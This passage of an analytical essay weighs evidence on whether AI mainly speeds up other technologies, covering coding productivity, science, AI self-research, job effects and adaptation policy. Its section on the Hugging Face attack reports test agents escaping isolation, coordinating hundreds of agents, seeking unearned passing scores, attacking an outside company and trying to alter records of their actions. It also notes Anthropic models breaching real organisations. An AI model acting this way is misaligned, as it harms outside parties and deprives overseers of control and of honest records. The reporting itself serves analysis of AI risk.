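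### Why finished products rise less than code

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the gain at each stage of production for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: those that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

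| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at nearly every stage because people still have to do much of the later work, such as reviewing changes and preparing a version for release. Demirer and colleagues summarise this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At very high values, either input can replace the other. They estimate a value of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one adds little without more of the other.

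A simplified version with only two inputs shows how strong this effect is. Suppose finished output Y depends equally on the amount of code, C, and on human work, H, and that each starts at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula is

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−⅓)

If AI doubles the amount of code and human work stays the same, finished output rises by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and an unlimited amount adds almost nothing more. Even with unlimited code, doubling the output would take about 59 per cent more human work. The full model has more stages, and the equal weights are an assumption, so the result is close to the measured 1.3 partly by luck. Whatever the weights, though, adding more code has little effect once code is plentiful.

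These data are also observational. A developer might adopt a new tool just as a busy project begins, although Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their earlier activity and found no difference in trends before adoption. The data mostly cover public projects and miss much of the software that companies write for their own use. Releases also come later than code, so some of the benefit may not have appeared yet.

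Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people were using the new software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people need longer to find the good ones.

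*So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found something similar in code packages for the programming language Python. Packages created after ChatGPT came out had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for those created in 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed, so AI may have had little to do with the increase.

It is hard to say whether other kinds of research would lose more or less of the gain along the way than software does. Most science has slow physical steps that software lacks, which suggests it would lose more. But new apps compete for the attention of people who already have plenty of them, and a cure for a common cancer wouldn't have that problem.

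### What scientists publish

The largest study of science as a whole is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and ran it on 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than the others. Hao and colleagues think this is because AI draws researchers to subjects with plenty of data.

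The threefold difference doesn't show that AI speeds up research threefold, because scientists who adopt AI may have more money, better-equipped colleagues or more ambition, and would then have published more anyway. The difference persists when Hao and colleagues compare scientists who started from similar positions, but this comparison can't account for every difference between the two groups. Most of the papers also used older forms of machine learning, such as programs that classify images, so the study provides little evidence about current models.

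*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reported more encouraging results. Papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, but this depended on how researchers used AI. Papers that adapted it to their own field did well on both measures. Both studies can be right, because a paper can combine ideas in a new way while covering the same data-rich topics as many others.

One widely cited result should be left out of the argument because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disavowed the paper behind it in May 2025, saying that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which an MIT doctoral student posted in late 2024, claimed that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 per cent more materials. The paper seemed to provide missing evidence from real industrial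 research, including the resulting patents and products, and no comparable study has replaced it.

### Proteins, mathematics and an enzyme

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, is the best-known case of AI speeding up a scientific task. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold 2 can usually predict one within hours. Enough time has passed to look for effects on research that depends on these shapes.

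Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that biologists still determine protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. Biologists seem to use AI predictions of structures to help with experiments rather than replace them. Compared with research on proteins whose structure was already known, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 per cent. But Hill and Stein found no sign yet that early-stage drug development was turning to these proteins.

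Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, likewise report that the study of novel proteins had been declining for years and stopped declining after AlphaFold 2 came out. This is a counterexample to the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found. AlphaFold 2 supplied information about neglected proteins, whereas most AI methods need data that researchers have already collected. The finding might not apply to every kind of data, though, and Mohnen and Gans, who also studied AlphaFold 2, warn that more experimental data is not necessarily broader data.

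Google DeepMind (2025) is more optimistic, citing an Innovation Growth Lab analysis which suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 per cent more novel experimental structures. The overall rate of submissions could still be unchanged, because the groups that adopted AlphaFold 2 may already have been the most productive, or they may have switched from familiar proteins to novel ones without doing more experiments.

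The Innovation Growth Lab found that AlphaFold 2 had only a moderate and mixed effect on patents, clinical articles and research on disease. Other recent advances in structural biology often had as large an effect. The lab suggests that five years may be too short for applications to appear, and that predicting structures is only a small part of developing a drug. Google DeepMind partly funded the analysis, which makes its modest conclusion more credible than a glowing one would have been, although the lab kept control of the methods and the report. So far, there is clearer evidence that AlphaFold 2 has changed which proteins biologists study than that it has brought new drugs closer.

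Research in mathematics doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or for results from patients. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. When Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can be very confident that the argument is valid, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI says that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The Next Web reported that the release includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and that this proof did not follow the standard procedure.

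If most of these results hold up, mathematics may be the science in which AI has gone furthest. But the count of 722 manuscripts, like a count of pull requests, measures output at only one step of research. Lean can't determine which results are interesting, which ones somebody would soon have proved anyway, or which ones other people can build on, so mathematicians still have to work that out.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much of the credit Claude deserved. A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. An estimate of the time Claude saved has to start from what the group already knew. If the group is right, Claude may have saved a few months at the end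 of a long project, or perhaps much less.

Even undisputed successes don't show how much AI speeds up research on average. Suppose a company tries AI on 100 research projects that would each have taken five years. AI cuts one of them to a month and makes no difference to the other 99. The company can truthfully announce a sixtyfold speed-up, but the total time spent on research has fallen by only about 1 per cent. To measure the average, researchers would have to list the projects in advance and count the failures too, as METR did with its programming tasks. The average can also mislead, because one discovery may be worth more than the other 99 projects combined. A few selected successes are good evidence of what AI can do at its best, which matters a great deal if the best case is a vaccine or a weapon.

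### AI research itself

The most striking figures come from AI companies reporting on their own work. In June 2026, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

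Both figures measure Claude's share of the work, which is different from a speed-up. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and left the rest alone, the bottleneck formula implies that research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be higher, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, since Claude takes time and people have to check its work.

Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI development, although staff say they are four times as productive. The difference is probably partly because staff overestimate their gains, as METR's developers did, and partly because the gains shrink between writing code and producing a better model, as they do between writing code and releasing software. An AI researcher with four times as much code still has to wait for a share of the company's computing power to test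 it.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

Epoch AI looked for signs of a speed-up in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, three AI models made the time estimates, and a developer's best days are weak evidence of their average output. The finding also covers only coding, the part of AI research where we would expect the largest gains.

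The best outside test of the rest is small. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and the judges may have been harsher because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both released stronger models since.

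Still, the failure fits the rest of the evidence. AI has become very good at carrying out research that somebody has specified, but it is less reliable at judging what the results mean or whether they are worth having. As long as people have to make those judgements, the feedback loop can't run as quickly as it otherwise would. If the next models can make them, much of the present evidence about bottlenecks will be out of date.

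### Where weak acceleration is established

Weak acceleration, meaning a speed-up of any size, is easy to show for single steps of research but much harder to show for whole projects. The table gives a rough judgement for each field.

| Field | What AI has probably sped up | What nobody has yet shown | Is weak acceleration established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing code, and to a smaller extent releasing it | An increase in software that people use | Yes |
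| AI research | Engineering and running experiments | A sustained doubling of overall progress | Very likely, but mostly on the companies' word |
| Mathematics | Finding proofs, many of them checked by computer | How much faster important results arrive | Probably |
| Structural biology | Predicting protein shapes, and work on neglected proteins | A higher rate of experimental structures | Yes, for basic research |
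| Drug development | Some early steps | More or faster new drugs | Not yet |
| Laboratory work by novices | Perhaps growing cells | Completion of a whole procedure | No, and only for 2025 models |
| Materials science | Unclear | Any reliable average, since MIT disavowed the main study | No |

The measured gains for whole projects are far smaller than the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. But they expect it only after AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, so today's modest gains can't refute their forecast. The gains are, however, evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the pace of technology in general.

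The evidence is thinnest for medicines and weapons, which people who say AI mainly accelerates other technologies tend to care about most. New drugs take so long to reach patients that an acceleration that began in 2025 might not show up in approvals until the 2030s. Governments and companies would have good reasons to keep the most worrying results on weapons secret.

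## Evidence that AI does more than speed up other technologies

AI could greatly speed up research and strong acceleration could still be false. Strong acceleration also requires that AI's other effects be smaller than that speed-up or result from it. This requirement is easiest to defend if AI is only a tool, because then all its dangers come from what people make and do with it.

The best account of AI as a tool is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to be about as transformative as electricity and the internet, which they also consider normal technologies. But they reject the idea of AI as a kind of separate species that decides its own future. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that superintelligence,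 as usually described, is incoherent.

### A tool that spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between a discovery and its effect on society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Each stage can only go so fast, and better models do little to speed up the later ones. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives air traffic control as an example of the last stage, since it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the downsides of not modernising it are obvious.

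They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One tool for predicting sepsis had seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that its use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The survey predates coding agents, so it is a poor guide to 2026.

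Narayanan and Kapoor's account supports the claim that AI is a tool more than the claim that it accelerates other technologies. They expect change over decades, and think that the social cost of experimenting on people and organisations puts a hard limit on how fast AI can add to knowledge. They doubt that progress in AI has kept up with the number of papers, which doubles in less than two years, because it is harder for new ideas to gain recognition in fields that publish more. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes "Could AI slow science?" from July 2025.

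The comparison with electricity also fits poorly with the strong claim. Electricity helped scientists, but it mattered mostly because people used it directly in homes and factories. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention AI companions and the psychological harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users. Those effects come directly from people using AI and would exist even if no other technology had advanced.

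### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that they looked at the most cautious users of AI, although the boldest users determine how fast it is adopted. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT immediately. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't contradict the low share of working hours that involve AI.

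The AI Futures Project is mostly concerned with three groups of users: AI companies, governments and armies. AI companies face few of the barriers that hold back a hospital. The project expects these companies to use AI to improve AI, and in 2025 it thought a self-improvement loop would begin within two to ten years. It also doubts that the limits on how fast AI can learn are fixed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may be due to how inefficiently current AI systems learn from data.

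The two sides also disagree about how to control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on auditing, monitoring and ordinary computer security. They consider alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people intend) useful but not essential. The AI Futures Project thinks these methods would work only for systems close to human ability. It compares more capable systems to foreign spies inside an intelligence agency, which needs good computer security but also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy.

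Narayanan and Kapoor answered that Scott Alexander's reply "mostly talks past us". They don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI, such as the need for customers, permits and real-world data, are outside the system, and an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They believe that benefits and risks arise from deploying AI, not from developing it, so society has many chances to intervene. This is a good argument about the economy but a weaker one about safety, because a single dangerous act might not give society any of those chances. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that someone could accept only one of them.

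Narayanan has since given self-improvement more weight. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that it holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he again expected the change to take decades. But allowing an exception for self-improvement is a real concession, because the AI Futures Project predicts that AI will improve itself.

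Newer evidence also casts doubt on their 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, so the prediction may still hold if read strictly. AI also persuades people directly, without speeding up any other technology.

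Neither side's view fits strong acceleration very well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool, but they expect technology to speed up only gradually. The AI Futures Project expects technology to speed up enormously, but it also expects the AI systems themselves to become a major danger. The claim that AI is dangerous mainly because it accelerates other technologies therefore requires AI that is as powerful as the AI Futures Project expects and as manageable as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Such AI is possible, since a system could be superb at chemistry and still do only what people ask. But this combination needs a separate argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who mix the two worldviews may contradict themselves.

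### Is AI worth more in research or in ordinary work?

Epoch AI's economic objection to strong acceleration is that research has added little to growth. American labour productivity grew about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022, and private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that. Adding a similar amount for public research gives 0.4 points, the 20 per cent share mentioned earlier. About half the growth came from capital deepening, meaning more machines, buildings and software per worker. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge accounted for much of the rest.

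The 20 per cent figure is probably too low, because new technology is part of the reason companies buy more machines. In the standard growth model, with labour earning 60 per cent of income, a productivity gain of 0.4 points raises output per worker by about 0.67 points once investment has caught up. Research would then account for about 35 per cent of the growth, which is still less than half.

Epoch AI also compares the effects of extra labour and extra research. Increasing all labour by 10 per cent raises output by about 6 per cent, while 10 per cent more research raises it by about a fifth as much, or roughly 1.2 per cent. However, the country spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour, so 10 per cent more labour is a far larger addition. If companies can assign AI workers to either, the fair comparison is between adding the same number of workers to each.

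The table uses Epoch AI's figures for that comparison. The last column uses a higher estimate, which assumes that research drives all productivity growth that doesn't come from capital.

| AI labour added, relative to ordinary labour | Extra output if it all does ordinary work | If it all does research | If it all does research, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 100% | 52% | 44% | 149% |

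On either estimate, a small amount of AI labour is worth more in research than in ordinary work, because it doubles the number of researchers while barely changing the total workforce. With a large amount, whether research is still the better use depends on which estimate is right. The calculation somewhat overstates the value of research, because it assumes that AI could do the physical parts, that returns to research stay the same over a twentyfold expansion, and that waiting years for the results doesn't reduce their value. Even so, Epoch AI's figures don't establish that ordinary work is the most valuable use of AI.

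Epoch AI has a better case about how people will use AI. When a company makes a discovery, most of the benefit goes to other companies and to customers, so the company has too little reason to use its AI for research. Research jobs also involve much more than thinking. Epoch AI judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do need abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. An AI that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs too. One Epoch AI author, replying to a critic, said he expects AI to match or surpass people at everything eventually, but that this doesn't make research its most valuable use.

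Epoch AI expected AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it automated research. So far the order looks less clear, because software engineering and parts of mathematics and AI research have changed faster than retail or construction, though no research field has been fully automated. Economic output is also an incomplete measure of value. A cure for cancer might add little to a country's measured productivity and still be worth more to its people than years of ordinary growth.

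### Young workers

If AI replaces ordinary workers, employment should fall, perhaps first among people whose tasks are easiest to hand over to AI. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Entry-level jobs in software and customer service are the usual examples. They did not find that AI was displacing workers across the whole economy.

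Other changes at about the same time would also have reduced hiring in many of the same jobs. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, and a change in American tax rules made software development more expensive. An earlier version of the study compared age groups within the same companies, and young workers in exposed jobs still did worse. This counts against the other explanations but doesn't eliminate them, because a company that stops hiring for any reason will soon have fewer young workers. Some employers may also have hired less because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not it already could.

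The gap also doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these jobs have disappeared. If employers hired fewer young programmers and more young nurses, the gap would widen even if total employment stayed the same. But if AI caused even half of the gap, it has already changed who gets hired, and it did so by doing the work itself. By contrast, nobody has yet shown that AI has brought more new drugs to patients.

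### The attack on Hugging Face

The most direct evidence against the idea that AI is only a tool comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked inside OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR, one of them from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them free use of its models but did not otherwise pay them.

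OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to measure their ability. Some were impossible because they contained mistakes. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Many looked for a way to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't complete. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the automated scoring worked.

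Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some ran experiments that risked their own scores to gain information for the group. Agents also tried to alter records of their actions. The agents succeeded in some places in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale.

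The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing some of the agents' activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report. However, OpenAI invited them to investigate, and its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agrees on the essentials. It describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

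The damage appears to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the exercises. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also breached real organisations, three in all, during tests the company had set up incorrectly.

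### A new kind of risk, or a badly contained tool?

There are good reasons to blame the containment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that the models were running without the safeguards that protect its public products, and that the main one was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release. Schneier compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experimental program that escaped and disabled much of the early internet. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recalls the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that are almost unavoidable in complex systems. If these comparisons are right, the remedy is mainly better engineering.

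But the Morris worm spread because its author wrote code to make it spread, whereas nobody told the July agents to attack Hugging Face. They arrived at that plan while pursuing a goal OpenAI had given them, and then organised hundreds of other agents to carry it out. With ordinary software, the same weak barriers and faulty exercises would have produced only a failed test. Whoever leaves barriers weak is at fault, but the danger also depends on what the system behind them can do.

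Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing had been "totally normal" and that companies had done the same for years. In his view, the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The attack therefore had two causes, the containment and the models' behaviour, and OpenAI's pauses and repairs dealt more directly with the containment.

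The incident is weak evidence that AI systems will try to take over, because these agents were trying to score well on a test and showed no sign of plans beyond it. It is much stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed, because OpenAI was still testing the model that did most of the damage. They could reasonably reply that connecting an agent to shared computers is already a kind of deployment, but then there are fewer chances to intervene before harm occurs than their four stages suggest.

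The attack was unusual because no human hacker had decided to carry it out. AI has clearly made hacking faster, and a defender of strong acceleration could describe the attack as an example of this, but that description doesn't account for the absence of a human decision.

### Which dangers come from AI itself?

The strong claim can be tested against each of the challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill and Moorhouse include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, races to grab resources in space, digital beings that deserve moral consideration, and a takeover by AI systems.

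The table gives rough judgements about whether each challenge would still arise in two hypothetical worlds. In the first, human researchers make all the same inventions just as quickly without AI. In the second, AI becomes just as capable, but other technologies keep advancing at their usual pace.

| Challenge | Fast inventions without AI | Capable AI without fast inventions |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Mostly no, but AI could help more people make old ones |
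| Races for resources in space | Yes | Not for a long time |
| AI-enabled autocracy | Partly, through better surveillance and weapons | Yes |
| Digital beings that deserve moral consideration | Only if people could copy brains into software | Yes, if AI systems can have experiences |
| AI takeover | No | Yes, but with fewer powerful technologies to exploit |

New weapons and races in space fit the strong claim well. But some of the danger from weapons may have nothing to do with acceleration. A chatbot that helps a beginner make a weapon from the 1970s gives more people access to an existing technology without advancing it. That wider access is closer to what Joy feared.

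The risk of autocracy fits less well with the view that AI mainly speeds up other technologies. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation, even if nobody invented a new weapon. This danger comes from the broad automation of work that Epoch AI expects, so the economic objection to strong acceleration is also relevant to AI's dangers.

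The moral status of digital beings has even less to do with other technologies. Nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences, or how to find out. But if an AI system could suffer, a company that ran a million copies of it might cause suffering on a huge scale, however slowly medicine or energy progressed.

Three of the five challenges therefore come at least partly from AI itself. But one danger can outweigh all the others, so someone could still defend the strong claim by arguing that autocracy, takeover and the mistreatment of digital beings are all much less likely or less serious than new weapons.

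Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They also think nobody can give it a meaningful probability, since there are no similar past events. The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war is also hard to give a probability, yet everyone takes it seriously. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent.

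If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the probabilities, the strong claim can't be established either. Nobody can show that the danger from AI itself is smaller than the danger from faster weapons research without some idea of how large each one is. The fourth premise of the case for relying on adaptation is that the main risks of AI are those of the technologies it speeds up, so there is support only for a weaker premise, that some of the main risks come from those technologies.

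## The case for adapting to AI and the evidence on it

Adaptation might still be the best response to many of AI's dangers, even if it can't deal with all of them. Britain cut pedestrian deaths partly through speed limits and road safety campaigns, without giving up cars. Doing the same for AI means putting defences in place before the harm becomes serious. Software companies had their first large-scale chance to try this in 2026.

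### From a capability to lasting damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI capability can lead to serious damage in five steps: a developer creates the capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. People can intervene before each step. The table, based on one of the paper's examples, applies these steps to a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid.

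| Link | What happens | What could prevent or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws | Not training it, or training it to refuse dangerous requests |
| Diffusion | The group gets access to the model | Releasing it in stages or only to vetted users |
| Use | The group attacks a power company | Avoidance: detecting intruders early, prosecuting attackers across borders |
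| Initial harm | The power goes off | Defence: fixing the flaws first, sharing information about attacks |
| Impact | Hospitals lose power and patients die | Remedy: backup generators, practised plans for restarting the grid |

The measures in the first two rows change what AI can do or who has it. The measures in the last three count as adaptation, because they would help even if every terrorist already had the model.

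Several modest measures can together provide strong protection. Suppose, for illustration, that avoidance prevents half of all attacks, defence stops 80 per cent of the rest, and remedies prevent three-quarters of the deaths from those that succeed. Deaths would fall to 2.5 per cent of what they would have been. But this assumes that each layer works equally well regardless of what happened at the previous one. A group skilled enough to avoid detection is probably also better at getting past the defences, and it might attack the backup systems too.

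Bernardi and colleagues think controls on AI itself will become less practical as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls also block good uses. For example, keeping virology out of a model so that it can't help a terrorist make a virus also prevents scientists from using it to fight one.

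The paper recommends a continuing cycle in which people identify risks, choose responses and measure whether they help. It calls society's capacity to keep doing this "resilience". It gives examples of defences but doesn't claim that they would work. The cycle can be very slow, as it was with smoking, which governments took decades to act against after its dangers were common knowledge.

### Adaptation buffers

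How much time defenders have depends on how quickly a dangerous capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She was replying to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

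Toner objects that the frontier gets more expensive every year while any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. A government can find out who is building the most powerful model by watching a few huge data centres, but to keep everyone from a model that could help make smallpox, it has to watch more and more people, because a laptop may soon be able to do what once took a world-class computing cluster. She compares this to the uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in its soil. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, formalises the point that as a capability gets cheaper, it becomes worth acquiring for more people, including those a government wants to keep it from.

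Toner therefore wants society to prepare before the buffer runs out. To defend against cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the best new models into defensive software before attackers can get equally good ones. Her suggestions for defending against biological attacks include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. She stresses that she isn't an expert in either field.

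The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a reasonable measure of the buffer, since developers can't control who uses a model once its weights are public. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January; its earlier estimate was three months. The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

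These estimates may be too low. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, perhaps because developers prepare for the public ones. If that applies to the four-month figure, the true lag is nearly eight months. However, private testers often run open-weight models through outside computing providers, and a provider that runs a model badly makes the gap look larger than it is.

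A few months matter because defenses take time to install. Suppose open-weight models match a dangerous capability four months after it first appears, and defenders need six months to install protection. If defenders start on the day it appears, society is exposed for two months. In general, the exposure is the delay before defenders start plus the installation time, minus the lag before open-weight models catch up. The figures in the table are illustrative.

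| Situation | Lag | Work starts | Time to install defences | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 months | At once | 6 months | 2 months |
| Faster defence | 4 months | At once | 4 months | None |
| Slower spread | 6 months | At once | 6 months | None |
| Good forecast | 4 months | 2 months early | 6 months | None |
| Late start | 4 months | After 4 months | 6 months | 6 months |

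With the shortest of Epoch AI's lags, society would be exposed for three months at the starting point, and with the lag for hacking it would not be exposed at all. So the estimates are too uncertain to show whether society would be exposed, even if everyone agreed on how long the defences take.

The buffer can also end before open-weight models catch up. Attackers might steal a closed model or bypass its safeguards, and Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

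### Resilience and defensive technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience at the centre of their policy. They recommended that governments hire more technical experts, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report harmful incidents and encourage defenders to use AI. Most of these measures would be useful even if the paper's forecasts about AI are wrong. They also argued that safeguards inside a model often can't work, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Programs that scan incoming email have a better chance of distinguishing the two.

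The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience may have to resort to more onerous and less effective measures later. But while one competent agency can guard a chokepoint, resilience requires thousands of hospitals, water companies and software maintainers to do their part, and many of them have little money or expertise to spare.

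Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as air filtering against disease and more secure software. His proposal is based on differential technological development, Bostrom's 2002 suggestion that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. This makes sense even if weak inevitability is true and every technology arrives eventually, because a vaccine is far more useful if it arrives a year before a new virus than a year after.

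Some technologies, such as air filters, protect people and are of almost no use to attackers. But a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and the result depends on whether someone fixes the flaws or exploits them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could still gain an advantage by getting the strongest models first and fixing flaws before weaker, widely available models can exploit them, an approach Anthropic tried in 2026.

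### Project Glasswing

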